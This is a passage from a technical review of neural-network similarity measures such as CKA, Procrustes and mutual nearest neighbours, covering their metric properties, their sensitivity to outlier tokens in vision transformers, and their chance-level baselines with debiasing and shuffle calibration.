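The second inequality is the ordinary triangle inequality for points in space. Since $Q_2$ preserves lengths, the first term on the right equals $\|XQ_1-Z\|_F$, which is $d(X,Z)$, and the second is $d(Z,Y)$. The proof works because rotations and reflections preserve lengths and combining any two of them gives another rotation or reflection. Combining two invertible linear maps also gives an invertible map, but these maps don't generally preserve lengths, so a distance based on the best unrestricted linear fit isn't guaranteed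 to satisfy the triangle inequality.

CKA is a cosine, and 1 − CKA is not a metric because it can violate the triangle inequality. For example, three models might vary along the same two directions, with variances in the ratio 1:0 in model A, 0.87:0.5 in model B and 0.5:0.87 in model C. CKA is 0.87 between A and B and between B and C, so each of those dissimilarities is 0.13. CKA between A and C is 0.5, so their dissimilarity is also 0.5, almost twice the sum of the other two. The angle itself, arccos(CKA), satisfies the inequality, and in this example the angles are 30, 30 and 60 degrees. Converting CKA to an angle preserves the ranking of pairs by similarity, so it doesn't affect the ordering in a heatmap or a search for the best-matching layer.

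Normalised Procrustes similarity is also a cosine and needs the same correction. Williams and colleagues checked how often the uncorrected version, one minus the similarity, violates the triangle inequality. Among 48 regions of the mouse brain, 17 of 1,128 pairs were involved in at least one violation. Among 100,000 sampled pairs of convolutional networks, 10,128 were, or about 10%. The networks had many near-identical representations, for which one minus the cosine behaves least like an angle. Using the proper distance also changed the tree that hierarchical clustering produced for the brain regions. mKNN needs no correction. The two models' sets for an image hold 2*k* neighbours in total, and one minus the score is the average share of these that appear in only one of the sets. Because the total is always 2*k*, this share obeys the triangle inequality.

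## Theory: dominant directions, outlying images and outlier dimensions

Linear CKA weights each principal component by the square of its variance, so one strong component can largely determine the score. In the two-cluster example, that component reflected a real division of the images that both models shared. A strong component can also come from a group of images that one model represents far from the rest, from a few images with unusually large activations, or from a single feature with enormous values. Many vision transformers produce such values, so it is important to know when they affect a score.

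### Moving part of the data

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out what happens to linear CKA when some images move and the rest stay put. Start with a centred representation matrix *X* and make a copy of it. In the copy, leave a subset *S* of the images in place and move all the others a distance *c* in one direction. As *c* grows, the CKA between the original and the copy approaches

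$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\;\cdot\;\frac{\|\bar x_S\|^2}{\overline{\|x\|^2}}\;\cdot\;\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}}$$

where $\rho$ is the share of images that stayed in place.

- The first factor is small when few images stay in place.
- The second is the squared length of the unmoved images' average position, divided by the average squared length over all images. It is large only if the original already placed the unmoved images together, away from the centre.
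- PR is the participation ratio of the original, $(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2/\sum_i\lambda_i^2$, where the $\lambda_i$ are the variances along its principal components. It counts the effective number of dimensions, from 1 up to the number of features.

Suppose a tenth of the images stay in place, the second factor is 0.1, and the participation ratio is 25. The limit is then 1/9 × 0.1 × 5, or about 0.06. It does not depend on the direction of the move.

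The formula follows from the definition of CKA. After a long move, almost all the variance in the copy lies along one direction, and an image's position along it depends only on whether the image moved. Let *m* be a list with 1 for each moved image and 0 for each unmoved one, after centring. The copy's Gram matrix is then nearly proportional to $mm^\top$, and CKA reduces to

$$\frac{\|X^\top m\|^2}{\|XX^\top\|_F\,\|m\|^2}$$

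This limit is high only if the original representation already varied mainly between the moved and unmoved images. Because *X* is centred, the vectors of the moved images sum to minus the sum of the unmoved ones, so $\|X^\top m\|^2=n^2\rho^2\|\bar x_S\|^2$. Substituting $\|m\|^2=n\rho(1-\rho)$ and $\|XX^\top\|_F=n\,\overline{\|x\|^2}/\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}}$ gives the limit. For a random subset, it is typically about $\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}}/n$, or 0.0005 for 10,000 images and a participation ratio of 25.

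Two special cases matter in practice. In the first, a single distant image can bring CKA close to zero, because moving every image but one has the same effect, after centring, as moving that one image the opposite way. In the second, a flat boundary separates *S* from the other images, and the other images move parallel to it. Every image stays on its own side and at the same distance from the boundary, so the same linear classifier works on both versions with the same margins, yet CKA still falls to the limit.

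Davari and colleagues tested this on artificial data. They drew 10,000 points from a 1,000-dimensional unit cube and another 10,000 from a cube shifted by 1.1 along the first axis, then moved the second cube in a random direction. Nothing changed inside either cube, but linear CKA soon fell below 0.2. The limit formula gives about 0.11 for this case. RBF CKA also fell below 0.2 at the larger bandwidths. It did not change when the bandwidth was 0.2 times the median distance, but they consider that setting much less informative because it captures only very local relationships.

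They then used the last hidden layer of a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Moving one class away from the others brought CKA close to 0, although the same linear classifier labeled over 90% of the images correctly before and after the move. Moving one image out of 10,000 also lowered CKA, but only at large distances. This fits the theory, in which one image has to move about 45 times the typical activation length, in a direction the other images don't use, before CKA falls to 0.7 at a participation ratio of 25.

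Whether these drops count as errors depends on what the score is meant to compare. Moving a whole class changes its distances to all the others, so a score meant to compare distances should reflect that change. The single-image result is harder to defend, because the other 9,999 images keep the same arrangement.

Davari and colleagues made these moves by hand, and they accept that some of the problematic ones may not arise in many applications. They say they don't intend to cast doubt on linear CKA or on earlier work that used it, but they urge particular caution when the training procedure is unknown or uncontrolled, as with publicly released pretrained models, which most ViT comparisons use. There is some evidence that such moves can arise in training. When they trained a network to produce an altered CKA heatmap, part of one class moved away from the other images, although they hadn't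 trained the network to do this.

### Block patterns from a few images

Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, found that a few images can dominate CKA after ordinary training too. They studied ResNets that were large relative to their training sets. The CKA heatmaps of these networks contain blocks of high similarity that span many layers. In those layers, the first principal component accounts for most of the variance, so the CKA between two such layers is roughly the squared correlation between their first components.

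A small group of images produced that component, with values along it orders of magnitude larger than those of most images. In one training run these dominant images all had blue backgrounds, and in another run of the same architecture they had white ones. A plain image in the matching colour activated the layers even more strongly than the photographs did. When Nguyen and colleagues left out the 10% most dominant images, the blocks disappeared in all three 164-layer ResNet runs they examined, and in one of those runs leaving out 1% was enough.

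Dominant images can raise or lower a similarity score. Layers of one network score high with each other because the same images dominate them all, while two training runs score low because different images dominate each. If the first components of two networks each separate a different tenth of the images from the rest, their squared correlation is (0.1/0.9)², or about 0.01. CKA would then be close to 0.01 even if the networks represented the other images similarly.

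The linear kernel gave the strongest blocks, but other kernels were also sensitive to these images. A cosine kernel discards the length of the activations but still groups the dominant images separately, and an RBF kernel places each of them far from every other image. With every kernel, removing the dominant images removed the blocks.

The networks performed well without the blocks. Nguyen and colleagues penalised the first component during training whenever it explained more than 20% of a layer's variance. The blocks disappeared, and accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly, for example from 74.1% to 75.1% for one network on CIFAR-100.

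The study did not include ViTs and focused on large networks trained on small datasets. A block in a ViT heatmap may have another cause, such as skip connections. Recomputing the heatmap without the most extreme 1% and 10% of the images takes little compute and can test whether those images cause the block.

### Which components a high score requires

In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) started with a table of random numbers the same shape as a set of electrode recordings from monkeys. They used an optimiser to adjust the numbers until their similarity score with the recordings was close to 1. During the optimisation, they measured how well the artificial data predicted each principal component of the recordings. They also trained a linear classifier to read task information from the artificial data, such as whether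 the monkey was attending to colour or to motion.

The artificial data acquired the strongest component first. Weaker components followed at moderate scores when the optimiser maximised an angular version of Procrustes similarity, but only at much higher scores when it maximised CKA. For one of the five sets of recordings, artificial data with a CKA near 1 still carried less task information than the recordings did. Random reference data with the same variance along each component gave nearly the same curves, so the implications of a given score depend largely on how the variance is distributed.

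The threshold for a good score also varied between sets of recordings. In one set, the artificial data carried most of the task information once the angular Procrustes score reached about 0.5, while in another the score had to exceed 0.8.

Cloos and colleagues also optimised two scores at once to see which combinations were possible. On the recordings they show, a high angular Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA, but a high CKA did not guarantee a high Procrustes score. For example, suppose two models share one direction with a variance of 1, and each also has 1,000 unrelated directions with a variance of 0.01 each. Ignoring chance correlations, CKA is 1/1.1, or 0.91, even though the shared direction holds only about 9% of the variance. Normalised Procrustes similarity is 1/11, or 0.09.

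These experiments used brain recordings, and the order in which components appeared partly reflects the optimiser. But Davari and colleagues cite consistent results from Ding and colleagues, who tested trained networks. CKA hardly changed when weak components were removed, even though classifiers trained on the remaining components did worse.

A direction can also gain weight in CKA when a layer repeats a feature. If a layer contains ten copies of a feature, the variance along their common direction is ten times that of one copy, and that direction's weight is a hundred times as large. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that duplicating features can by itself push CKA towards zero.

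### High-norm tokens and massive activations in ViTs

Three kinds of extreme value occur in transformers. A high-norm token is a patch token whose vector is many times longer than its neighbours'. A massive activation is a single extremely large value in a token's vector. An outlier dimension is a feature whose values are far larger than other features'.

*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet et al., 2023) found high-norm tokens in DINOv2, OpenCLIP (an open reproduction of CLIP) and the supervised DeiT III, but not in the original DINO. In the largest DINOv2 model, 2.37% of patch tokens had a norm above 150, while most had norms below 100. The high-norm tokens first stood out around layer 15 of 40 and appeared only after the first third of training. They usually lay in patches that closely resembled their neighbours, such as plain background.

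*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that in the large CLIP and DINOv2 ViTs, fewer than four activations per image were far larger than all the others. These activations always occurred in the same features, but in different patches from image to image.

| Model | Extreme values |
|---|---|
| DINO | none found |
| DINOv2 | none in the small and base models; in later layers of the large model; from about layer 15 of 40 in the largest |
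| CLIP and OpenCLIP | after layer 6 of 12 in OpenCLIP ViT-B/16; from layer 13 of 24 in CLIP ViT-L |
| DeiT III | present, even in the small model |
| MAE | no massive activations, but one feature of ViT-L (number 927) is large in every token |

Model size does not reliably predict whether a model has outliers. Darcet and colleagues found them only in the three largest sizes of DINOv2, but *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* reports them in small DeiT III and base OpenCLIP models, with at least as many in the base OpenCLIP model as in a larger version. It also warns against using attention maps to find outliers, because some patches in the large DINOv2 model drew very strong attention without having a high norm at the output. The choice of layer may explain part of this mismatch, since Sun and colleagues found that this model's massive activations are gone from the output of the last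 layer.

Darcet and colleagues removed the high-norm patches by training models with a few extra register tokens. Accuracy hardly changed, and DINOv2 features became much better for locating objects. In the largest DINOv2 model with registers, Sun and colleagues found the massive activations in one particular register and in none of the patches, so leaving the registers out of the representation matrix also leaves out the massive activations.

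*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) traced the outliers in OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 to fewer than ten MLP neurons. Editing these neurons' activations could move the outliers to any patch, or into an extra token added after training. Moving them into the extra token left ImageNet accuracy at 71.3%. Switching the neurons off instead lowered it by about 20%, so the model needs the large values somewhere.

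Researchers disagree about what the high-norm tokens do. Darcet and colleagues argue that they store information about the whole image. A classifier given one high-norm token per image identified aircraft models with 79.1% accuracy, compared with 17.1% for an ordinary patch token. Sun and colleagues argue that massive activations act as constants. Accuracy barely changed when they replaced CLIP's massive activations with their average over many images, or when they fixed every register in DINOv2 at its average. Both accounts could be right if one or two features of a token hold a large constant and the others carry information about the image.

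However, *Robustness Tokens* (2025) reports that adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to mislead a model, shift the massive activations in large OpenCLIP, DINOv2 and DeiT III models.

*Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (Varma, Rufail and colleagues, 2026) uses sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into more interpretable features. It associates high-norm tokens with background and texture, and registers with objects and other high-level content. If this association holds, the outliers could vary with the background of the probe images. However, the paper studies layer 8 of the small DINOv2 model and defines outliers as the 2.37% of patches with the highest norms. The small model has no distinct group of outliers, so those patches may be only the upper end of the normal range.

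### When extreme values change a score

Centring removes any feature that is constant across images, however large its value. CKA and Procrustes then compare the variation between rows of the matrix, which depends on how the researcher turns tokens into rows.

Two hypothetical models each divide an image into 256 patches and have 768 features. They are identical except that the first has about five high-norm tokens per image, with a standard deviation of 2 across images, at varying positions. In one feature, these tokens have the value 200 and every other token has 0. The other 767 features each have a variance of 1 across patches, or 0.05 after averaging over an image's patches. Their participation ratio is 50 both before and after averaging.

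If the outlier feature adds a variance *v* to other features with total variance *T* and participation ratio *P*, and is uncorrelated with them, the two scores are

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+P\,(v/T)^2}},\qquad \text{Procrustes}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+v/T}}$$

| Rows of the matrix | Linear CKA | Normalised Procrustes |
|---|---|---|
| CLS token | about 1 | about 1 |
| Average of the patches, exactly five outliers in every image | 1 | 1 |
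| Average of the patches, number of outliers varies | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| All patches joined into one long row | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Each patch as its own row | 0.14 | 0.71 |

**CLS token.** The massive activations found so far in ViTs lie in patch tokens or registers, so a CLS row doesn't contain them. They can still influence the CLS token through attention, but centring removes the part of their contribution that is the same for every image. A feature that is large in every token, like feature 927 in MAE, also appears in the CLS row. Centring removes it if its value is constant across images, but variation of even a few per cent could affect the comparison.

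When patch tokens are averaged and every image has exactly five high-norm tokens, the average of the outlier feature is always 5 × 200/256, or 3.9, and centring removes it. If the number of these tokens varies between images, the average varies too, with a variance of 2.44. This is only 6% of the total variance, but CKA falls to 0.91. CKA would fall to 0.49 if the variance of the other features were spread evenly over all 767 of them, because no other feature would then have comparable variance.

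When all patches are joined together, the positions of the outliers matter even if their number and value never change. The same feature at 256 positions gives 256 columns, each of which is 200 for a few images and 0 for the rest. Together they account for half of the total variance. Procrustes drops more than CKA here because the extra variance is spread over many directions, none of which is strong enough to dominate the squared weights.

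Treating each patch as its own row matches the situation in Davari and colleagues' theorem, with 2% of the rows moved a long way in one direction. The outlier feature has a variance of 766, all in a single direction, while all the other features have a combined variance of 767. CKA falls to 0.14 even though the models agree on everything else. If both models had outliers in the same patches but were otherwise unrelated, CKA would be misleadingly high, at 0.98. Some overlap is plausible, since the outliers in several models occur in plain background.

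Layer normalisation greatly reduces the problem. It divides each token by the standard deviation of its entries, so no entry in a token of 768 features can exceed √767, or 27.7, before the learned rescaling. In the last row of the table, measuring CKA after normalisation but before this rescaling raises it from 0.14 to about 0.98. This supports Walmer and colleagues' decision to take their layer-by-layer plots from normalisation layers, although the learned rescaling could enlarge an outlier feature again.

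### Nearest neighbours under Euclidean distance and cosine similarity

Extreme values affect neighbour scores differently because every row counts equally. In the case with one row per patch, the high-norm tokens are far from all other tokens under both Euclidean distance and cosine similarity, so they have only one another as neighbours. But only 2% of the rows lose their neighbours, and the others lose only about 2% of theirs, so mKNN would be about 0.96.

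A large constant feature leaves Euclidean distances unchanged, but without centring it alters cosine similarities by pulling every image towards the same direction. With a constant of 200, two images whose other features form perpendicular vectors of length 6 have a cosine similarity of 0.999. For a large constant *c*,

$$\cos\approx 1-\frac{\|x-y\|^2}{2c^2}$$

where *x* and *y* hold the other features. The ranking of neighbours by cosine similarity therefore approaches the ranking by Euclidean distance. The neighbours change only where angle and distance would have disagreed, as with two images that point the same way but differ greatly in length.

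*From Plato to Aristotle* notes that a nonlinear change to all distances can lower CKA without affecting mKNN if it keeps the distances in the same order. Outlier features can still affect neighbour scores, because a feature that varies enough between images to dominate every distance also determines the neighbours.

### The missing measurement

No published study appears to measure how much high-norm tokens or massive activations change similarity scores between ViTs. The closest study is *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025), which restricts the last attention layer to either registers or patches and uses CKA to compare the resulting CLS output with the normal one. It concludes that registers dominate the global representation in large models. But it compares each model with an altered version of itself, so it doesn't show how outliers affect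 a comparison between two models.

The evidence from language models is more direct. Sun and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Timkey and van Schijndel, who found that a few features with values of up to 3,000 dominate several standard similarity measures in GPT-2. For ViTs, the calculations above show that a large distortion is possible under some choices of rows, but its actual size is unknown. A researcher could test this directly by computing the same score before and after using Jiang and colleagues' method to move a model's outliers out of the patches.

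### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to measure similarity where the extreme values are absent or small, such as at the CLS token or after layer normalisation. This changes what the score describes, since a score for the CLS token gives little information about the patches. A model trained with registers avoids high-norm patches, but it is a different model from the one trained without registers.

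Another option is to drop the first principal component or the most extreme images. Nguyen and colleagues found that removing the first component greatly weakened the blocks in their heatmaps. But a strong component may carry the main thing two models share, as in the two-cluster example, so it is safer to report the score both with and without that component.

Whitening stops any one direction from dominating, but it brings back CCA's problems with noisy directions and wide layers. A ridge penalty is a compromise, but the researcher has to choose its strength. Rescaling each feature to the same variance would deal with a single outlier feature, but rotating the features first would then change the score.

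Rank-based scores limit the influence of outlying images. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (Soares, Gawade and colleagues, 2026) proposes the triplet similarity index, the share of image triplets for which two models agree on whether the first image is closer to the second or the third. A related index measures how often the models agree on which of two separate pairs of images is closer together. Corrupting a few images can change only the comparisons that include them. If 2% of the images are corrupted, 94% of triplets contain none of them (0.98³), so the triplet index can change by at most 0.06. The index for pairs can change by at most 0.08.

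These indices don't measure the size of differences, and unrelated representations score about 0.5 instead of 0. A triplet index of 0.75, which the two-cluster example would give, is therefore halfway between chance and full agreement. The guarantee covers outlying images but not outlier features, because a feature that dominates the distances between all images changes every comparison, and ranking can't undo that.

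Davari and colleagues recommend using several measures and interpreting each result according to the kind of similarity it measures. Agreement between CKA and Procrustes is weak confirmation, because both give more weight to high-variance directions. Disagreement can be more informative. A CKA far above the Procrustes similarity suggests that the models share a few strong directions and little else, while a low CKA with a high neighbour score suggests a few displaced rows or a change in the larger distances. Reporting the first component's share of the variance and the participation ratio alongside the score helps readers tell these cases apart.

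## Theory: how high a score chance alone produces

Unrelated representations rarely score zero, because in a finite set of images even unrelated features covary slightly by chance. Linear CKA sums the squares of these covariances, so positive and negative values can't cancel, and the squares add up over the hundreds of thousands of feature pairs between two ViT-B layers. This chance score is the null baseline.

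The same effect is visible in the Gram matrices. In a wide layer, the vectors of two unrelated images are nearly perpendicular, so the largest entries are on the diagonal, where each image is compared with itself. Both matrices then have a large diagonal and small entries elsewhere, and this shared pattern raises their CKA. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports a CKA of 0.976 between unrelated random representations with 200 images and 8,192 features, and attributes it to these diagonal terms.

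### The chance level of linear CKA

Suppose each layer has *d* independent features with variance 1 (isotropic data) and the two layers are unrelated. The chance level then follows in three steps.

1. The covariance between a feature of *X* and a feature of *Y* averages zero, but its square averages 1/(*n* − 1), as Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, prove. There are *d*² such pairs, so CKA's numerator is about *d*²/*n*.
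2. In the denominator, each layer contributes *d* variances of about 1, plus about *d*² accidental covariances among its own features. Together these come to about *d* + *d*²/*n*.
3. Dividing gives

$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{chance}}\approx\frac{d^2/n}{d+d^2/n}=\frac{d}{n+d}$$

For the 768 features of a ViT-B, the formula gives a chance score of 0.43 with 1,000 images and 0.07 with 10,000. With 200 images and 8,192 features, it gives 0.976.

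Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, cite a version for layers of different widths, which simplifies to

$$\sqrt{\frac{d_X}{n+d_X+1}\cdot\frac{d_Y}{n+d_Y+1}}$$

With 1,000 images, two unrelated ViT-L layers (1,024 features each) would have a CKA of 0.51, and unrelated ViT-L and ViT-S layers (1,024 and 384 features) would have a CKA of 0.37. CKA can therefore rise with model size even if the models' representations are unrelated.

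Real layers are not isotropic, and their chance level is usually lower. The exact average over all shufflings of the images is known from statistics, where linear CKA has an older name, the RV coefficient. Josse and Holmes (2013), in *Measures of dependence between random vectors and tests of independence. Literature review*, give it as

$$\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}_X\,\mathrm{PR}_Y}}{n-1}$$

where PR is the participation ratio of each layer, measured on the same *n* images. The reason is short. Averaging a centred Gram matrix *L* over all shufflings removes every pattern except the distinction between diagonal and off-diagonal entries, and leaves $\frac{\mathrm{tr}(L)}{n-1}H$, where *H* is the centring matrix. CKA's numerator then averages $\mathrm{tr}(K)\,\mathrm{tr}(L)/(n-1)$, and $\mathrm{tr}(K)/\|K\|_F$ is the square root of the participation ratio.

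This agrees with the isotropic formula. A sample of 1,000 images from 768 isotropic features has a measured participation ratio of about 434 rather than 768, because chance covariances make the variance look larger in some directions than in others. Dividing 434 by 999 gives 0.43 again.

The isotropic rows of the table give upper limits for layers of that width, and the third row shows a layer whose variance lies mostly in a few directions.

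| Comparison | 1,000 images | 5,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA, CLS tokens, 768 isotropic features | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| CKA, all patches joined, 150,528 isotropic features | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| CKA, participation ratio of 25 | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.002 |
| mKNN, *k* = 10 | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.001 |

A dominant direction lowers the score that chance produces, but it also lets a single shared pattern determine the score, as in the two-cluster example.

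Chance inflates the score of related representations too. Suppose the true CKA, the score with unlimited images, is 0.25, and the data are otherwise isotropic with 768 features. The expected score is then about 0.58 with 1,000 images and 0.30 with 10,000. Gröger and colleagues prove that for a fixed number of images, CKA in this setting approaches 1 as the layers get wider, whatever the true value. Josse and Holmes describe a simulation in which the ordinary score rose only from 0.85 to 0.99 as the relation between two tables went from none to very strong.

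### Chance levels of the other scores

The mKNN baseline is much lower and does not depend on width. If two representations are unrelated, each of an image's *k* neighbours in the first has a *k*/(*n* − 1) chance of being among its *k* neighbours in the second. With *k* = 10 and *n* = 1,000 images, the expected overlap is 10/999, or about 0.01. Researchers can use the same *k* for every model, whereas the architecture fixes *d*.

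The baseline for Procrustes similarity grows with width, as CKA's does. It can be higher than CKA's because CKA squares correlations, which shrinks small accidental ones, while Procrustes uses them unsquared. For isotropic data with far more images than features, random-matrix theory gives a normalised similarity of roughly $0.85\sqrt{d/n}$. That is about 0.23 for 768 features and 10,000 images, three times the CKA baseline.

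Gröger and colleagues tested the other scores on random data. RSA stayed near zero because it correlates only the comparisons between different images, after subtracting their mean. Their version of SVCCA, which first projects each layer onto a small, fixed number of directions, hardly changed with width. PWCCA rose close to its maximum once the number of features reached the number of images.

### Searching over layers

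Many studies compute a score for every pair of layers and report the highest. The highest of many accidental scores is above their average, so the search adds a second inflation to the first. Gröger and colleagues bound it for unrelated models with $L_A$ and $L_B$ layers:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{maximum}]\;\le\;\mu+C\sigma\sqrt{\log M},\qquad M=L_AL_B$$

Here $\mu$ is the average chance score of a layer pair, $\sigma$ measures how far chance scores rise above it, and $C$ can be 3. The layers need not be independent of each other.

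Two 12-block ViTs have 144 pairs of blocks, and two 24-block ViTs have 576. The search term is proportional to the square root of the logarithm of the number of pairs, which rises from 2.23 to 2.52, so four times as many comparisons raise the term by only 13%.

The size of that term depends on $\sigma$. If we know only that a score lies between 0 and 1, $\sigma$ could be as large as 0.5, and the bound would exceed 1 and be useless. For linear CKA, shuffled scores typically have a standard deviation of about $\sqrt2/n$ or less, which is 0.0014 for 1,000 images. With $\sigma$ near that value, the search adds at most about 0.01 for either depth. Moving from ViT-B to ViT-L raises the isotropic baseline by 0.07 through width alone, so width is a larger problem than the search for CKA with 1,000 images. The search matters relatively more for mKNN, which has a baseline of 0.010. Its standard deviation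 is about 0.001 if the images behave independently, and the bound then allows the search to add up to 0.007.

These estimates are rough because chance scores have a long upper tail. *Exact first moments of the RV coefficient by invariant orthogonal integration* (2022) traces this skew to the uneven variances of the two layers' components. The bound also assumes one average $\mu$ for all layer pairs, but layers with different participation ratios have different baselines. A search over unrelated models will therefore tend to pick the layers with the highest participation ratios.

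### Debiased and minibatch CKA

Debiased CKA removes the inflation analytically by replacing the standard estimate of HSIC, the quantity in CKA's numerator and denominator, with one that averages to the true value. Kornblith and colleagues added it to a later version of their CKA paper, and Murphy and colleagues recommend it whenever features outnumber images.

1. Compute the Gram matrix *K* of each layer and set its diagonal to zero.
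2. Centre the remaining entries with slightly altered divisors:

$$\tilde K_{ij}=K_{ij}-\frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{l}K_{il}-\frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{l}K_{lj}+\frac{1}{(n-1)(n-2)}\sum_{l,m}K_{lm}\qquad(i\ne j)$$

3. Keep the diagonal at zero, multiply the two centred matrices entry by entry, add up the products and divide by *n*(*n* − 3). The result is the unbiased HSIC.
4. Do the same for each layer with itself, and divide as in ordinary CKA.

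The order of the first two steps matters because ordinary centring spreads part of the diagonal over the other entries, so deleting the diagonal afterwards leaves some of the bias. An earlier correction, the modified RV coefficient, centres first, and Josse and Holmes report that it is still biased for unrelated data.

Unrelated representations score about zero on debiased CKA, and sometimes slightly below it. Murphy and colleagues compared a random table with 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns with others that had between 10 and 250,000 columns. Ordinary CKA rose with the number of columns, while the debiased score stayed near zero.

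They also compared two convolutional networks with brain scans of people viewing the same 720 images. Ordinary CKA was only slightly higher for correctly matched images than for shuffled ones, so most of the score did not depend on how the brain responded to particular images. Debiased CKA was near zero for shuffled images. For correctly matched images, it was small but positive in early visual areas, and it recovered the known resemblance between these areas and early network layers.

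Minibatch CKA saves memory by computing the same unbiased HSIC on batches of images. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2020) introduced it because networks with many wide layers produce too many activations to hold in memory at once. The method computes the three HSIC terms in each batch, averages each term over the batches, and then calculates CKA from the averages. The HSIC estimate must be unbiased because, with ordinary HSIC and batches of 32 images, unrelated layers with 768 isotropic features would score 0.96.

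Shekhar and colleagues used this version to compare MoCo-v3 with MAE on 1,024 images in batches of 32, and saw no noticeable change with batch sizes up to 1,024. Small batches do make the estimate noisier, even though its HSIC terms are unbiased, because 32 batches of 32 images contain only 3% of the pairs among all 1,024 images.

### Calibration by shuffling

Debiasing needs a new derivation for each score. Gröger and colleagues instead measure the baseline directly, by a procedure that works for any score:

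1. Compute the score *s* with the images correctly paired.
2. Shuffle the rows of *Y*, so that each image in one model is paired with a random image in the other, and compute the score again. Repeat this *K* times.
3. Sort the *K* + 1 scores, including the real one, and take the value 95% of the way up as the threshold $\tau$. With 200 shuffles, this is the 191st of 201 scores.
4. Rescale the real score so that the threshold becomes zero and a perfect score stays at 1:

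$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\!\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\;0\right)$$

The *p*-value is the share of the *K* + 1 scores that are at least as high as the real one. With *K* = 200 shuffles, it can't be lower than 1/201, or about 0.005.

In the earlier example, the true CKA was 0.25 and the expected score with 1,000 images was 0.58. The threshold was about 0.44, so the calibrated score was 0.14/0.56, or 0.25. Gröger and colleagues found similarly close agreement between calibrated and debiased CKA on artificial data. They also applied the method to the last layers of DINOv2 and AugReg (a family of supervised ViTs), using 1,024 images and several model sizes. The threshold rose with the combined width of the two layers (correlation 0.88).

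They recommend at least 200 shuffles. This takes little compute for CKA and mKNN because each shuffle only reorders existing Gram matrices or neighbour lists. For linear CKA, 200 shuffles added 20 milliseconds per layer pair on an old graphics card. Procrustes and CCA take longer because they need a new matrix decomposition for each shuffle.

If a study reports the best layer pair, it should calibrate the maximum score. Each shuffle applies the same reordering to every layer of the second model, which preserves the relations between that model's layers. After each shuffle, the researcher recomputes the whole grid of scores and records the highest, then uses these maxima to set the threshold. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) uses this procedure with 500 shuffles. Calibrating each pair separately and then taking the best one does not work. In simulations with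 2 to 128 unrelated layers per model, the result still rose with depth.

*From Plato to Aristotle* identifies a weakness in calibrating the maximum of ordinary CKA. The layer pair with the highest baseline sets the threshold, and it may not be the pair with the highest real score. Suppose that with 1,000 images the last layers of two models have a participation ratio of 20 and a CKA of 0.30, and the middle layers have a participation ratio of 200 and a CKA of 0.25. The last layers alone would have a calibrated score of about 0.29, since their baseline is only 0.02. But the middle layers raise the maximum over shuffled layers to about 0.20, so the calibrated maximum is (0.30 − 0.20)/0.80, or about 0.13. In a pair of larger models with a middle participation ratio of 250 and the same best score, the calibrated maximum would fall to 0.07, although the last layers were equally similar.

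The distortion can be large. *From Plato to Aristotle* reports that calibration changed the correlation between model size and similarity from 0.68 to −0.85 for the LLaMA-1 language models, which bears directly on claims that larger models converge. mKNN and debiased CKA avoid the problem because their baselines are the same for every layer pair (zero for debiased CKA). For CKA, it is therefore safer to debias each score first and use shuffling only to correct for the search.

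### Images that come in groups

Shuffling assumes exchangeability, meaning that if the models were unrelated, every pairing of their images would be equally likely. This can fail if images come in groups, such as classes or frames from the same video. In that case, Gröger and colleagues recommend restricted shuffles that reorder either the images within each group or the groups as wholes.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that a set has 5,000 images in 50 classes, and that each of two models gives all the images in a class the same vector. The models place the classes in unrelated ways, and each has a participation ratio of 20. Only 50 independent positions can be compared, so the chance level is 20/49, or 0.41. Shuffling all 5,000 images freely breaks up the classes and gives 20/4,999, or 0.004, which would make the unrelated models appear strongly related. Shuffling whole classes, with the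 images in each kept together, gives the correct baseline of 0.41.

Shuffling images only within their classes tests whether the models agree on anything beyond the classes. In the two-cluster example, a free shuffle of the 1,000 images gives a CKA of about 0.001, so calibration hardly changes the real score of 0.9996. If animals are shuffled only among animals and vehicles only among vehicles, the shuffled score is also about 0.9996, and the calibrated score falls to about zero. Both results are correct, because the models share the division into animals and vehicles and nothing else.

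Image sets in ViT comparisons, such as Walmer and colleagues', often have this structure. A free shuffle on such a set tests only whether two models have any relation at all, which is a low standard when both networks can recognise objects.

### Centered kernel distance

Debiased CKA still has a small bias. Its numerator and denominator are each correct on average, but the average of a ratio is not the ratio of the averages. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, prove that no estimator can remove this bias completely. In their example, every unit of one network has the same response pattern. Each unit of the other has that pattern with probability *p* and an unrelated one otherwise. The true CKA is

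$$\frac{p}{\sqrt{2p^2-2p+1}}$$

When a researcher observes a random sample of units, the probability of each possible sample is a polynomial in *p*, so the average of any estimator is also a polynomial in *p*. The true CKA is not a polynomial, so no estimator of it can be unbiased over a whole range of *p*. A similar argument rules out an unbiased estimator for squared Procrustes distance.

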